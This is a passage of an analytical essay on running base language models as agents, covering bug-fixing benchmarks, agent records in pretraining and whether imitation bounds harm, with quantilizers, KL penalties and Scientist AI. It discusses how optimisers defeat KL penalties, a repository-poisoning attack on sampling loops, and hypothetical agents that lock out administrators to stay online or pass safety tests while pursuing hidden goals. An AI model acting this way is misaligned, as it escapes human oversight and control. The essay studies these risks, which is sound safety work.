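The scores depend heavily on whether the model is writing the kind of text it was trained on. On 100 of the bugs, Qin and colleagues compared four ways of laying out the same record, keeping the task and each model's weights the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 4 percent of the bugs with JSON, a strict data format of nested brackets and quotation marks. It fixed 22 percent with plain headings, 27 percent with tags alone, and 33 percent with a mixture of headings and tags, which the team finally chose. MiMo-V2.5 went from 15 percent with JSON to 42 percent with the mixture.

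The opening steps from another model's run matter less than the format, but they still matter. Removing all three steps lowered Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14. With just one opening step, Qwen fixed 28 percent and MiMo 32 percent. Replacing the opening steps with ones written by a different model changed no score by more than 3 points. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because longer openings began to contain parts of the solution.

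They present the opening steps mainly as a demonstration of the format. The steps may also help because they come from a strong agent, so an accurate predictor should continue the record as a strong agent would. Similarly, Karvonen's chess model played better when its activations indicated a strong player. Separating the two effects would require testing opening steps that have the right format but show poor judgement.

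### Solving a task once and solving it every time

MiMo fixed bugs in 37.7 percent of attempts on average, but its chance of success varied widely from bug to bug. In eight attempts at each of 500 bugs, it fixed 82 every time, 215 in some runs but not others, and 203 never. If it had had a 37.7 percent chance on every bug, it would have fixed 98 percent of them at least once, rather than 297 of the 500, and probably none of them all eight times.

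More than half of MiMo's successes came on bugs that it fixed unreliably. About 1,508 of its 4,000 attempts succeeded. The 82 bugs it fixed reliably account for 656 of those successes, and the other 852 are spread over 215 bugs that it fixed about half of the time.

Neither of the two weakest models fixed any bug reliably. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, fixed 121 bugs at least once but no single bug in all eight runs.

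The single-attempt success rate applies to someone who runs the loop once. Benefiting from eight attempts requires a way to recognise a successful one, such as a set of tests, and the plain loop has none. The higher, eight-attempt rate may be the relevant one for assessing danger, because someone trying to break into a system can try eight times and needs to succeed only once.

### Where the runs go wrong

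Qin and colleagues examined 300 runs each by the two best models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed code in about three quarters of its runs, but only 44 percent of those changes worked. MiMo-V2.5 changed code in two thirds, and 63 percent worked. When MiMo failed, it typically kept reading files and never started editing. Repetition ended 3 percent of Qwen's runs and 8 percent of MiMo's. The program ends a run for repetition only if the model gets stuck again after a hint to try something else.

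They also compared both models with their post-trained versions, which ran in the ordinary SWE-agent program without the special format. Since the set-up changed along with the model, the differences aren't a clean measure of what post-training does, but they do show which parts of the job a base model does badly:

| Share of runs or cases (percent) | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
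|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 34 | 49 | 38 | 74 |
| Ran tests | 86 | 97 | 77 | 100 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32 | 64 | 28 | 57 |
| Submitted the work | 21 | 52 | 27 | 89 |

Base models run tests almost as readily as post-trained models but are much worse at acting on the results. After a failed test, base models made another valid edit in less than a third of cases.

Base models are also bad at stopping. Qwen's base model fixed the bug in 34 percent of runs but submitted its work in only 21 percent, so in at least 13 percent of all runs it fixed the bug and never submitted the fix. The test program counted these runs as successes anyway. In practical use, a model run in a loop like this could keep working after it reached a correct solution and damage it.

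The models rarely seemed to cheat by looking up the answer online. In the audit of network use mentioned in the first section, Qin and colleagues found that 144 of 24,000 runs tried to get online, and only 17 seemed to be looking for the published fix. Even if all 17 succeeded only because they found it, no model's score would drop by more than 0.23 points. The audit doesn't cover other shortcuts. Still, we should expect low numbers, because next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for passing tests. A base model has no incentive to cheat beyond copying what its demonstrators did.

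### Why another team measured zero

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Before They Can Solve*. They ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the task description alone. Five fixed none of the issues, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version fixes 80.6 percent. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fixed 20.2 percent, probably because it was familiar with the format of agent records, Yu and colleagues think. They write that base models can't manage the successive tool calls that such tasks require.

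The two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model that both teams ran from start to finish. Without opening steps, it fixed 24 percent of a sample of 100 bugs in Qin and colleagues' test, and chance could explain the difference from the other study's 20.2 percent. For this model, the opening steps account for most of the gap between the headline results.

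Qin and colleagues didn't test the five models that scored zero, so nobody knows what they would score with a friendlier format and a hint or two. But other experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that format was a large part of the problem. They gave base models an unfinished agent record that ended with a label for the next tool call. One model wrote prose there instead of a command in 48 percent of cases, and in more than half of those it went on to invent the tool's output or a message from the user. This tendency is why the loop cuts a model off after each command.

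Even with an added line asking for exactly one edit, the model sometimes failed to produce a command, usually because it copied that line instead. Typing the first few characters of the command for the model helped, because ordinary prose no longer fitted as a continuation. In a trial on eight records, this raised the share of usable commands from 27 to 50 percent. Letting the model write a short plan before the command lowered the share from 56 to 38 percent, because the plan gave it more prose to continue.

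A loop needs many usable commands in a row, so format errors compound like any others, and a model can score zero even when most of its individual steps are fine. Qin and colleagues tracked format errors in a model they had trained. An early version wrote 88.8 percent of its steps in a usable form, and a later one 99.4 percent. If a single malformed step ended a run, the early version would get through 30 steps 3 percent of the time, and the later one 84 percent.

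A score of zero can also have a mundane cause. Yu and colleagues report that one model scored zero in a related test because the server was overloaded, then scored 34.7 percent when they ran it again. They added safeguards against this.

Seven of the twelve start-to-finish results on SWE-bench Verified are well above zero, so the two studies don't support a general claim that base models cannot act as agents. The studies also show that a base model needs someone to arrange the text so that a command is the natural continuation.

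### Taking over at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues wanted to measure ability without the formatting problem, so they let base models take over runs that stronger agents had nearly finished. Their method goes like this:

1. Collect successful runs by strong post-trained models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.
2. Replay each run and find the first change to the code after which all the required tests pass. This is the decisive step.
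3. Show a base model everything before that step, and test what it does next.

Suppose an agent reads files for eight steps, makes an edit at step 9 that doesn't help, and fixes the bug with a second edit at step 12. The base model takes over after step 11, just before the decisive step, and has three steps to finish the job.

Ten base models tried this on 98 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Within eight attempts, the weakest finished 18 percent and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, finished 68 percent. Within 32 attempts, the range was 36 to 84 percent. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with longer and harder tasks, the models finished 2 to 38 percent within eight attempts. So DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fixed nothing on its own, could often supply the edit that fixed the bug.

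This shows that the model can write working code in context, but the percentages may overstate its ability as an agent. By the decisive step, a much stronger agent has already found the right file, ruled out wrong explanations and perhaps written half of the fix. The tasks are also ones that a strong agent is known to have solved. The model isn't tested on the work leading up to the last edit, where MiMo's base model often got stuck.

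In a second test, base models picked out a working edit more often when asked to choose it than when judged by the probabilities they assigned, which matters for a loop that samples from those probabilities. Yu and colleagues collected other models' failed attempts at the decisive step and set three of them beside the edit that passed the tests. After adjusting for length, the base models gave the working edit the highest probability 27 percent of the time on average on the DeepSWE questions and 37 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. When the models saw all four edits side by side and had to name the best, they were right 39 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, and a little more often if they could reason first.

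The base models could distinguish working edits from failing ones to some extent, but this ability hardly showed in the probabilities they gave the edits, and the loop samples its actions from those probabilities. This fits the earlier chess and mathematics results, where models had more ability than their typical output showed. The comparison is hard, though, because the failing edits came from strong models and would look plausible to most programmers. Differences in writing style between models could also affect the probabilities.

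The third measure is the probability that a base model gives to the successful edit, expressed as bits per byte of text. All three measures rank the ten models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. With the DeepSWE records, the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation for HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, was −0.39. Ten models is a small sample, but much of what separates good agents from poor ones seems to be present before post-training.

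### Agent records in pretraining

The best clue to where this ability comes from is Qin and colleagues' own model, which they tested at every stage of pretraining. The first stage used general text. The second used better text, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no agent records. After this stage, the model fixed 10.15 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The third stage added records resembling agent runs, and the score rose to 27.30 percent. Two more stages raised it only to 30.65 percent.

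The second stage taught the model to write valid tool calls 97 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of its runs produced a code change that the test program could apply. After the third stage, 64 percent did, and the model got stuck in repetitive loops much less often. In the second half of the third stage, the bug-fixing score rose by more than 4 points, while the average score on the team's ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and code barely changed.

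However, the third stage also quadrupled the length of text that the model trained on, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Bug-fixing runs are long, and the second-stage model had to work beyond the length it was trained on. Either change could have caused the jump.

An experiment by Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA helps to separate the effect of agent records from that of long texts. They gave a base model 100 billion tokens of midtraining on very long texts, once with agent records and once without, and then fine-tuned each version identically. The fine-tuned model solved 59.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified without any midtraining, 60.5 percent after midtraining without agent records, and 63.5 percent after midtraining with them. Most of the gain therefore came from the records, even though they were only about a tenth of the data. This suggests, but does not prove, that agent records were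 also the main cause of the jump in Qin and colleagues' model. Heavy fine-tuning can hide differences that would be large in a base model, and gaps of about one point are within the normal variation between runs.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba showed that training on agent data before fine-tuning helps with web research. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 300 billion tokens, many of them synthetic. For one type of text, a language model read a question and wrote a plan and a first tool call, but the call was never executed. For another, they took real agent runs, including failed ones, and inserted alternative actions at each step. They followed these with the agent's actual choice and its result, and ended the text with whether the outcome was right or wrong.

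They fine-tuned the original and the new base model on three data sets. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, the new model scored 31.4, 39.9 and 38.8 percent, compared with 26.9, 28.6 and 24.5 percent for the original. Averaged over several benchmarks, nearly half of the total benefit came from the first 15 billion tokens of extra pretraining. Unlike in Singhal and colleagues' comparison, the original model got no extra pretraining, so some of the gain may come from more training of any kind. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports similar diminishing returns for a small model, whose APTBench score rose with the logarithm of the amount of agent data.

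Claims about agent data often rest on APTBench, and they need some care. The APTBench paper attributes large gaps between models of similar size to whether their pretraining included text suited to agents. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 38.8 on the benchmark's software questions and SmolLM3-3B scored 24.3. But these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Yu and colleagues also checked 1,682 of the questions and found that 43 percent had a wrong official answer or more than one right answer. In one question, two options were identical but only one counted as correct. The benchmark's averages still track post-trained performance well, so it may be a fair way to rank models, but a single score is hard to interpret.

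Training on records of agent runs isn't enough by itself, either. GLM-4.5's midtraining included synthetic agent runs, according to Su and colleagues, but the model fixed only 16 to 20 percent of the bugs in Qin and colleagues' test.

### Whether such a model still counts as untrained

A model that learned from a million agent runs during pretraining is still a base model by the strict definition in the first section, since no weights change afterwards. But such pretraining can closely resemble fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues lay out their agent records as chats and compute the loss only on the agent's own turns, because training on the tools' outputs as well led to worse results. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations works the same way, except mainly that it happens later and without the surrounding text. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes training closer to pure prediction, in which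 the loss covered everything in 500,000 agent runs, so the model also had to learn what the environment would return.

The source of the records matters more than how the loss treats them. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues for including runs from real development environments, in which an agent typed commands and got genuine results. Producing such runs in bulk requires a working agent, which in practice means a post-trained model. A base model trained on these runs therefore learns to predict an agent that reinforcement learning has already shaped.

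Developers also tend to keep only successful runs. All 500,000 runs in SWE-Universe were successful. This selection builds outcome conditioning into the data, because a model trained to predict only successful runs gives the probability of each action given success, even when nobody asks for success. Training on these runs is close to the retraining that Douglas and colleagues studied, except that another model supplied the runs.

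Training on agent records should cause less self-delusion than training on human writing. A programmer's published fix leaves out the conversations and years of experience behind it. An AI agent's record usually contains everything the agent saw during the task, and often its reasoning too. The main thing missing is the knowledge in the agent's weights, some of which the imitator may lack.

The two best models' scores of 34 to 39 percent are the right estimate of how a current base model would perform as an agent. The closest figure for what a model can learn from ordinary human text is the 10 percent that Qin and colleagues' model reached before its third stage of training. That model still had other help, because each run began with three steps from a trained agent and the second stage had included examples of following instructions. But it was also working with longer texts than it had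 trained on, which probably lowered its score.

A model can learn bad habits as well as skills from records of agent runs. Singhal and colleagues filtered out runs in which the agent found the solution in the project's version history or on the internet, or kept inspecting the same files. A model that learned from unfiltered records would do these things about as often as the agents did.

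## Whether imitation limits harm

A model that can fix a third of a set of real software bugs can also do damage with the same commands. One reason to expect disasters to be rare is that the loop imitates human demonstrators, who rarely cause them.

To state this formally, let B be the set of trajectories that end in disaster. Let P_dem(τ) be the probability that the demonstrators would produce the trajectory τ if they were in the loop's place, and P_loop(τ) the probability that the loop produces it. The total variation distance between the two is

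TV = ½ × Σ |P_loop(τ) − P_dem(τ)|

where the sum runs over all trajectories. No event can differ in probability by more than this distance, so

P_loop(B) ≤ P_dem(B) + TV

If the distance is zero and the demonstrators cause a disaster in one run in a million, the loop causes disasters at the same rate. The bound requires no assumptions about the model's goals or its understanding of harm. It also suggests why an imitator might be safer than a planner, whose search may find a harmful action that no person would have considered.

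### Why rare disasters are hard to rule out

In practice the distance is never zero, and it grows over a run. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 at every step to actions the demonstrators would never take, the distance reaches 0.18 after 200 steps. The bound then allows a disaster in 18 percent of runs, however careful the demonstrators were. Most departures from their behaviour would be harmless, but these add to the distance just as harmful ones do.

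A bound on the ratio would be more useful. If the loop is never more than c times as likely as the demonstrators to produce any given trajectory, then

P_loop(B) ≤ c × P_dem(B)

and rare disasters stay rare. But log-loss does little to keep this ratio small. Suppose people take a destructive action once in a billion opportunities, and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. This overestimate, by a factor of a million, adds only 0.001 to the average loss. The reverse error, in which people take an action once in 1,000 opportunities and the model gives it one in a billion, adds about 13 times as much. Pretraining therefore penalises a model much more for ruling out what people do than for allowing what they almost never do.

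An imitator is especially likely to overestimate the probability that demonstrators would take an action when the situation is unfamiliar. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imitator in a new setting has to give some probability to actions the demonstrators would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. This is correct reasoning under uncertainty, so a better reasoner with the same data would do it too.

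Missing information can cause disasters even when the loop's visible behaviour matches the demonstrators' exactly. For example, administrators might delete a database only after a colleague confirms by phone that a backup exists, while the logs record the deletions but not the calls. If one database in ten has no backup, a loop that deletes databases as often as the administrators do will destroy the only copy in a tenth of its deletions, although the administrators never destroyed one. The bound still holds, but only if the trajectories it compares include whether there was a backup. Self-delusion can make this worse, because the loop may then treat its own deletion as evidence that somebody had checked for a backup.

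The amount of harm also depends on the number of actions. If one action in a million is seriously harmful, a person who takes 200 actions a day will do serious harm about once in 14 years, while a service that takes a million a day will do it about once a day. People doing the same amount of work as the service would cause the same harm, so replacing them one for one wouldn't add any. But people's good safety record doesn't show that far more activity would be safe.

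The premise that the people a model imitates rarely cause disasters is open to doubt. A base model's training data includes the work of intruders as well as careful system administrators, and the text already in its context affects which of them it imitates.

### Quantilizers

A plain loop reproduces typical behaviour, so developers have a reason to draw several samples and keep the best. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out how much risk such selection can add. She proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution D of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

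The quantilizer spreads a probability of 1 over actions that had a total probability of q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let C(a) be the harm that action a does, with C(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and summing over all actions gives

E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C] / q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10 percent of actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of D, and choosing from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes that a quantilizer with q = 1 reproduces D. A loop that only samples from a perfect model also reproduces D, so it adds no expected harm beyond that of D and gains nothing from selection.

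Taking the best of ten samples has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, and the probability of that is at most 10 × D(a), so one selection can increase expected harm at most tenfold. If the program selects again at every step, these factors multiply, and six steps can increase expected harm up to a million times. Suppose a disaster requires one particular action at each of six steps, and people take each of these actions 1 percent of the time. They would cause the disaster once in a trillion runs. If the score always favours the harmful action, the best-of-ten loop takes it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, at each step, and causes the disaster once in about 1.3 million runs. Simulating ten complete runs and carrying out only the best one would increase expected harm at most tenfold.

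The loop approaches these limits only if harmful actions happen to score highly. Even so, MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilizers. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to choosing a whole policy at once in tasks with finitely many states, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing that policy.

The guarantee also assumes that whatever the score leaves out is a cost, but Carey considers the case where it can also be a benefit. Suppose half of people's actions are dangerous experiments and the other half are precautions that make up for the danger. If the experiments score higher, a quantilizer could keep them and drop the precautions. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. This is a strong argument for the plain loop when nobody can say what might go wrong, but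 it requires the imitation to be exact.

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks with faulty scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping figure for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

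In practice, a quantilizer has to use a model of people in place of D, so Taylor's bound limits harm only relative to that model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing gives little advantage over the model itself, because more selection makes the results more dangerous as well as more powerful. The most impressive of many samples might come from a character unlike any trusted person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

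### An imitator that asks for help

These problems would be much smaller if an imitator never gave an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with nearly this property. A demonstrator has to be available to take over at any time. The imitator considers many models of the demonstrator, each with a probability, and chooses each action as follows:

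1. Rank the models from most to least probable. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

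Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will copy a file with probability 0.9 and delete it with probability 0.1, while another assigns copying probability 1. The imitator copies the file with probability 0.9, asks the demonstrator with probability 0.1, and never deletes the file on its own initiative. It also avoids self-delusion, because only the demonstrator's choices change the models' probabilities.

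The main assumption is that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. If this model starts with probability w, the imitator always keeps it with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it keeps this model, no action is more than twice as likely at any step as it would be if the demonstrator were acting. The factor can reach two because the demonstrator may also take the action after the imitator asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking for help shrinks towards zero.

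One illustration is a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help with an average of 487 recommendations per run, about 4 percent of the total, and no client quit.

Their theorem about disasters is much weaker than this example suggests. It limits the probability of any event that the demonstrator would rarely cause. But with two possible actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the limit is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about 10^(−42,800). The theorem is therefore useful mainly for events the demonstrator would never cause. These remain impossible unless the imitator discards the true model, which has at most a 1 percent chance of happening with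 these settings.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that no computer model will match a real demonstrator exactly. Their analysis also excludes demonstrators who act on information missing from the record. A base model in a sampling loop has no demonstrator to ask.

### Optimising close to a learned imitator

To constrain an agent trained to earn reward, developers often penalise it for moving too far from an imitative base model. The usual measure is the divergence D_KL(π ‖ β), where π is the agent's policy and β is the base model's. If β were a trusted person's actual policy, the penalty would deter the agent from doing anything that person never does, because giving such an action any probability would make the divergence infinite.

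A model of the person doesn't give the same protection. If an operator never presses a certain button and an imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.005, the imitator's divergence from the operator is only about 0.005 by the measure used in training. An agent that presses the button with probability 0.005 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator.

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large enough to defeat the penalty. They analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes like this:

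1. Take any hypothesis that fits the demonstrators' behaviour so far. Change it so that they switch to maximising some reward once a particular event happens for the first time.
2. Because the event has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well.
3. If describing the change takes Δ extra bits of program, the imitator gives the changed version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
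4. Once the event happens, an agent can therefore start maximising the reward at a total cost in divergence of about Δ bits at most.

If Δ is 20 and the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, an agent that may diverge from the imitator by 20 bits can make the switch every time. An overestimate of the switch's probability that causes a small risk in a plain sampling loop can therefore make the switch nearly certain after optimisation. More training data hardly helps, because the divergence needed depends only on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, and there will always be fairly simple events that haven't happened before.

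Cohen and colleagues tested part of this theory with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model as the student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats it learned to say nothing, and with 10 it sometimes did so. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the agent's divergence.

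A budget of 10 nats can turn a one in 22,000 chance into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher like the agent's, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

The experiment shows an optimiser exploiting a simple behaviour to which the imitator still gave some probability. It doesn't show that dangerous policies are generally simple enough to exploit in this way, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and their training were too weak to test the whole theory. The theory also concerns an imitator that no computer could run. They reply that it describes extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so the imitator's failure is a warning about increasingly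 careful machine learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the penalty also doesn't protect against errors in the reward when extreme errors are too common.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator among those it considers, it assigns zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, so any agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can't do it either. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

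### Predictors that explain people instead of imitating them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that imitating people is dangerous in itself, even if the imitation is perfect. People deceive others and try to preserve themselves, and a model could learn these tendencies from text. If the model then became far more capable than a person, for instance by running many copies in parallel, these ordinary human flaws would be a serious danger.

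Their alternative is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that statements are true without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it, and in *Introducing LawZero* he compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The training data would keep what people say separate from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data would record this as evidence that the company made the statement, but would leave open whether the product is safe. A base model continuing the company's web page would instead predict more reassurance.

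In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their central requirement is that training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, so that it doesn't directly favour predictors that manipulate people. They also argue that a serious disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors do so. The proof depends on both of these points and on other assumptions.

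The weakest point is probably the claim that coordinated errors are rare. If a disaster required 30 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability would be 10^(−30). But errors in a neural network can share a cause, so one learned flaw might produce all 30. The training requirement is meant to make such a flaw an unlikely accident, but no experiment in the paper measures how unlikely. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into suitable training data but doesn't provide a finished method.

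Existing base models don't meet these conditions, because they learn to continue documents. Training them on agent runs that developers selected for success also lets outcomes influence what they learn. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train its main components from scratch. The safety case for Scientist AI therefore doesn't cover sampling from a language model.

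### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can make even a perfectly honest predictor part of an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carrying that action out.

If the goal is to keep a website online for a year, the predictor might estimate a 0.90 probability of success if the program installs the usual updates and 0.97 if it also locks out the administrators who could shut the site down. Both estimates may be correct and made without any motive, but the program still locks the administrators out because that option has the higher probability. The predictor could also estimate what a person would do next, but sampling actions from those estimates would recreate the imitation loop and all its problems.

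In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and propose to build a system with a great deal of intelligence but little of the other two. The short program supplies goals and the ability to affect the world. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the guarantees don't preclude using the predictor in an agentic system. They want any agency to be in code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a guardrail. Before each action, the system would estimate how much the action raises the odds of specified harms compared with doing nothing, and refuse if the increase exceeds a threshold.

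The guardrail would stop the website program from locking out the administrators if somebody had listed loss of human control as a harm. But a person with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the argument about the predictor's own motives, but it shows that safety also depends on who controls the surrounding program.

The guardrail's reliability depends on how the program finds its proposals. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. A planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and it may choose one of them because it scores well. If a plain sampling loop proposes a harmful action once in a million steps, and the guardrail's mistakes are independent of the loop's, a harmful action gets through once in a billion steps. The mistakes would probably not be independent if the same model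 proposed and checked the actions, because whatever made it propose a harmful action could also make it underestimate the harm.

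## Whose behaviour the loop continues

A base model's training data includes the work of administrators and intruders, novels full of villains and, by now, the output of other AI systems. The loop may continue any of these, but the bound on an imitator's harm treats the demonstrators as one group with one accident rate.

### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

Suppose a log shows someone trying to restart a crashed web server. They have found that the disk is full, so their next command will most likely free space. If that fails, they will most likely try a different method. A model that predicts such logs well will therefore act as if its goal were to get the server running, although nobody trained it to run servers. The goal belongs to the people who produced the logs, and the model has to account for it to predict what they do next.

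In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *how would a language model become goal directed*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano lists this as the first of five routes:

| Route | Training needed after pretraining |
|---|---|
| The model imitates an agent that has goals | None |
| Someone asks which action would have led to a stated result, as in "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____" | None |
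| The model learns to reason about consequences in order to predict better, and this reasoning generalises in unexpected ways | None, but it would have to arise during pretraining |
| A developer fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning to achieve a goal | Yes |
| A program uses the model to predict the results of many actions and picks one by its results | None |

The second route is outcome conditioning, and the fifth is the planner from the first section.

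Christiano thinks imitation poses little risk as long as the model imitates someone with good aims. Another participant in the thread adds that even if the person has bad aims, imitating them doesn't produce superhumanly clever actions. The third route worries Christiano most, though he calls it more speculative. A predictor has to divide its limited computation among many questions, and a model that did so by reasoning about consequences might predict better than one that followed fixed rules, in which case training would favour it. If such a model came to have a goal of its own, it might keep predicting well and passing safety tests only because that served the goal. Christiano knew of no worrying examples when he wrote the answer.

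Christiano also describes how an attacker could exploit the first route by publishing code repositories in which a long stretch of typical model output comes just before a skilful attack on the repository. People rarely write text that resembles model output, so a model trained on these repositories would still predict human writing normally. But in a sampling loop the text fills up with the model's own output, and the model might then continue with an attack. Christiano considers such cases much less important than his five routes.

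### One model, many characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy encyclopedia to show how a predictor comes to imitate one author at a time. Three kinds of author write equal numbers of articles. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author, and nothing in it identifies the author.

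Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then sampled new ones. Of the new articles, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only the third. Most of the new articles gave a consistent account of this world, although the network's output as a whole did not.

If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author of the third kind draws from the first set half of the time. By Bayes' rule, each statement from the first set therefore doubles the odds that the author is of the first kind rather than the third. The probability is 2/3 after one such statement and 97 percent after five. A probe that Andreas applied to the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author 98 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, that is about the best possible accuracy, because an author of the third kind has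 a one in 16 chance of drawing all five statements from the same set.

When the network writes an article, it samples the early statements at random, then continues as the kind of author who would have written them. The same can happen in a shell session. Suppose one in 1,000 training logs comes from an intruder and the rest come from administrators. At some point in the session, intruders copy the password file half the time, and administrators do so once in 1,000 times. If the loop samples that command, the probability that the session belongs to an intruder rises from 0.1 to 33 percent, and the loop becomes much more likely to continue as an intruder would. An accurate model still produces an intruder session in only one of 1,000 runs on average, but in those sessions one harmful action is likely to lead to others.

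Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot built on a base model as an improvising actor. They compare it to a player in the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, the model doesn't choose a character at the start. Many characters fit the text, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and his co-authors credit the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022) with the idea that the model is a simulator and the characters are its "simulacra".

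Hubinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor must model the writer and also other people, objects and events. This may be why a base model that has written a command will readily invent the computer's output.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a more recent paper from Anthropic, applies the idea to current models. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

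Characters from pretraining can also reappear after post-training, which mainly refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the phrase with the goal of making paperclips. They point out that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, which are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The opening phrase already implied a secret goal and the model filled in a familiar one, so its answer is poor evidence that it had a secret goal beforehand.

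### What changes when a program executes the output

A sceptic can reply that predicting what an agent would say doesn't make the predictor an agent, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Shanahan and colleagues agree about the base model, which in their view has no beliefs or goals of its own. They think users who coax it into making threats have not uncovered its true character, because it has none.

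*FAQ*, an online essay on "goal agnosticism", argues that this makes base models safe by default. Pretraining gives a predictor no reason to care about the state of the world, even if it can write the words of characters who do care. It can imitate so many things that a random text is extremely unlikely to lead it to imitate a malicious AI.

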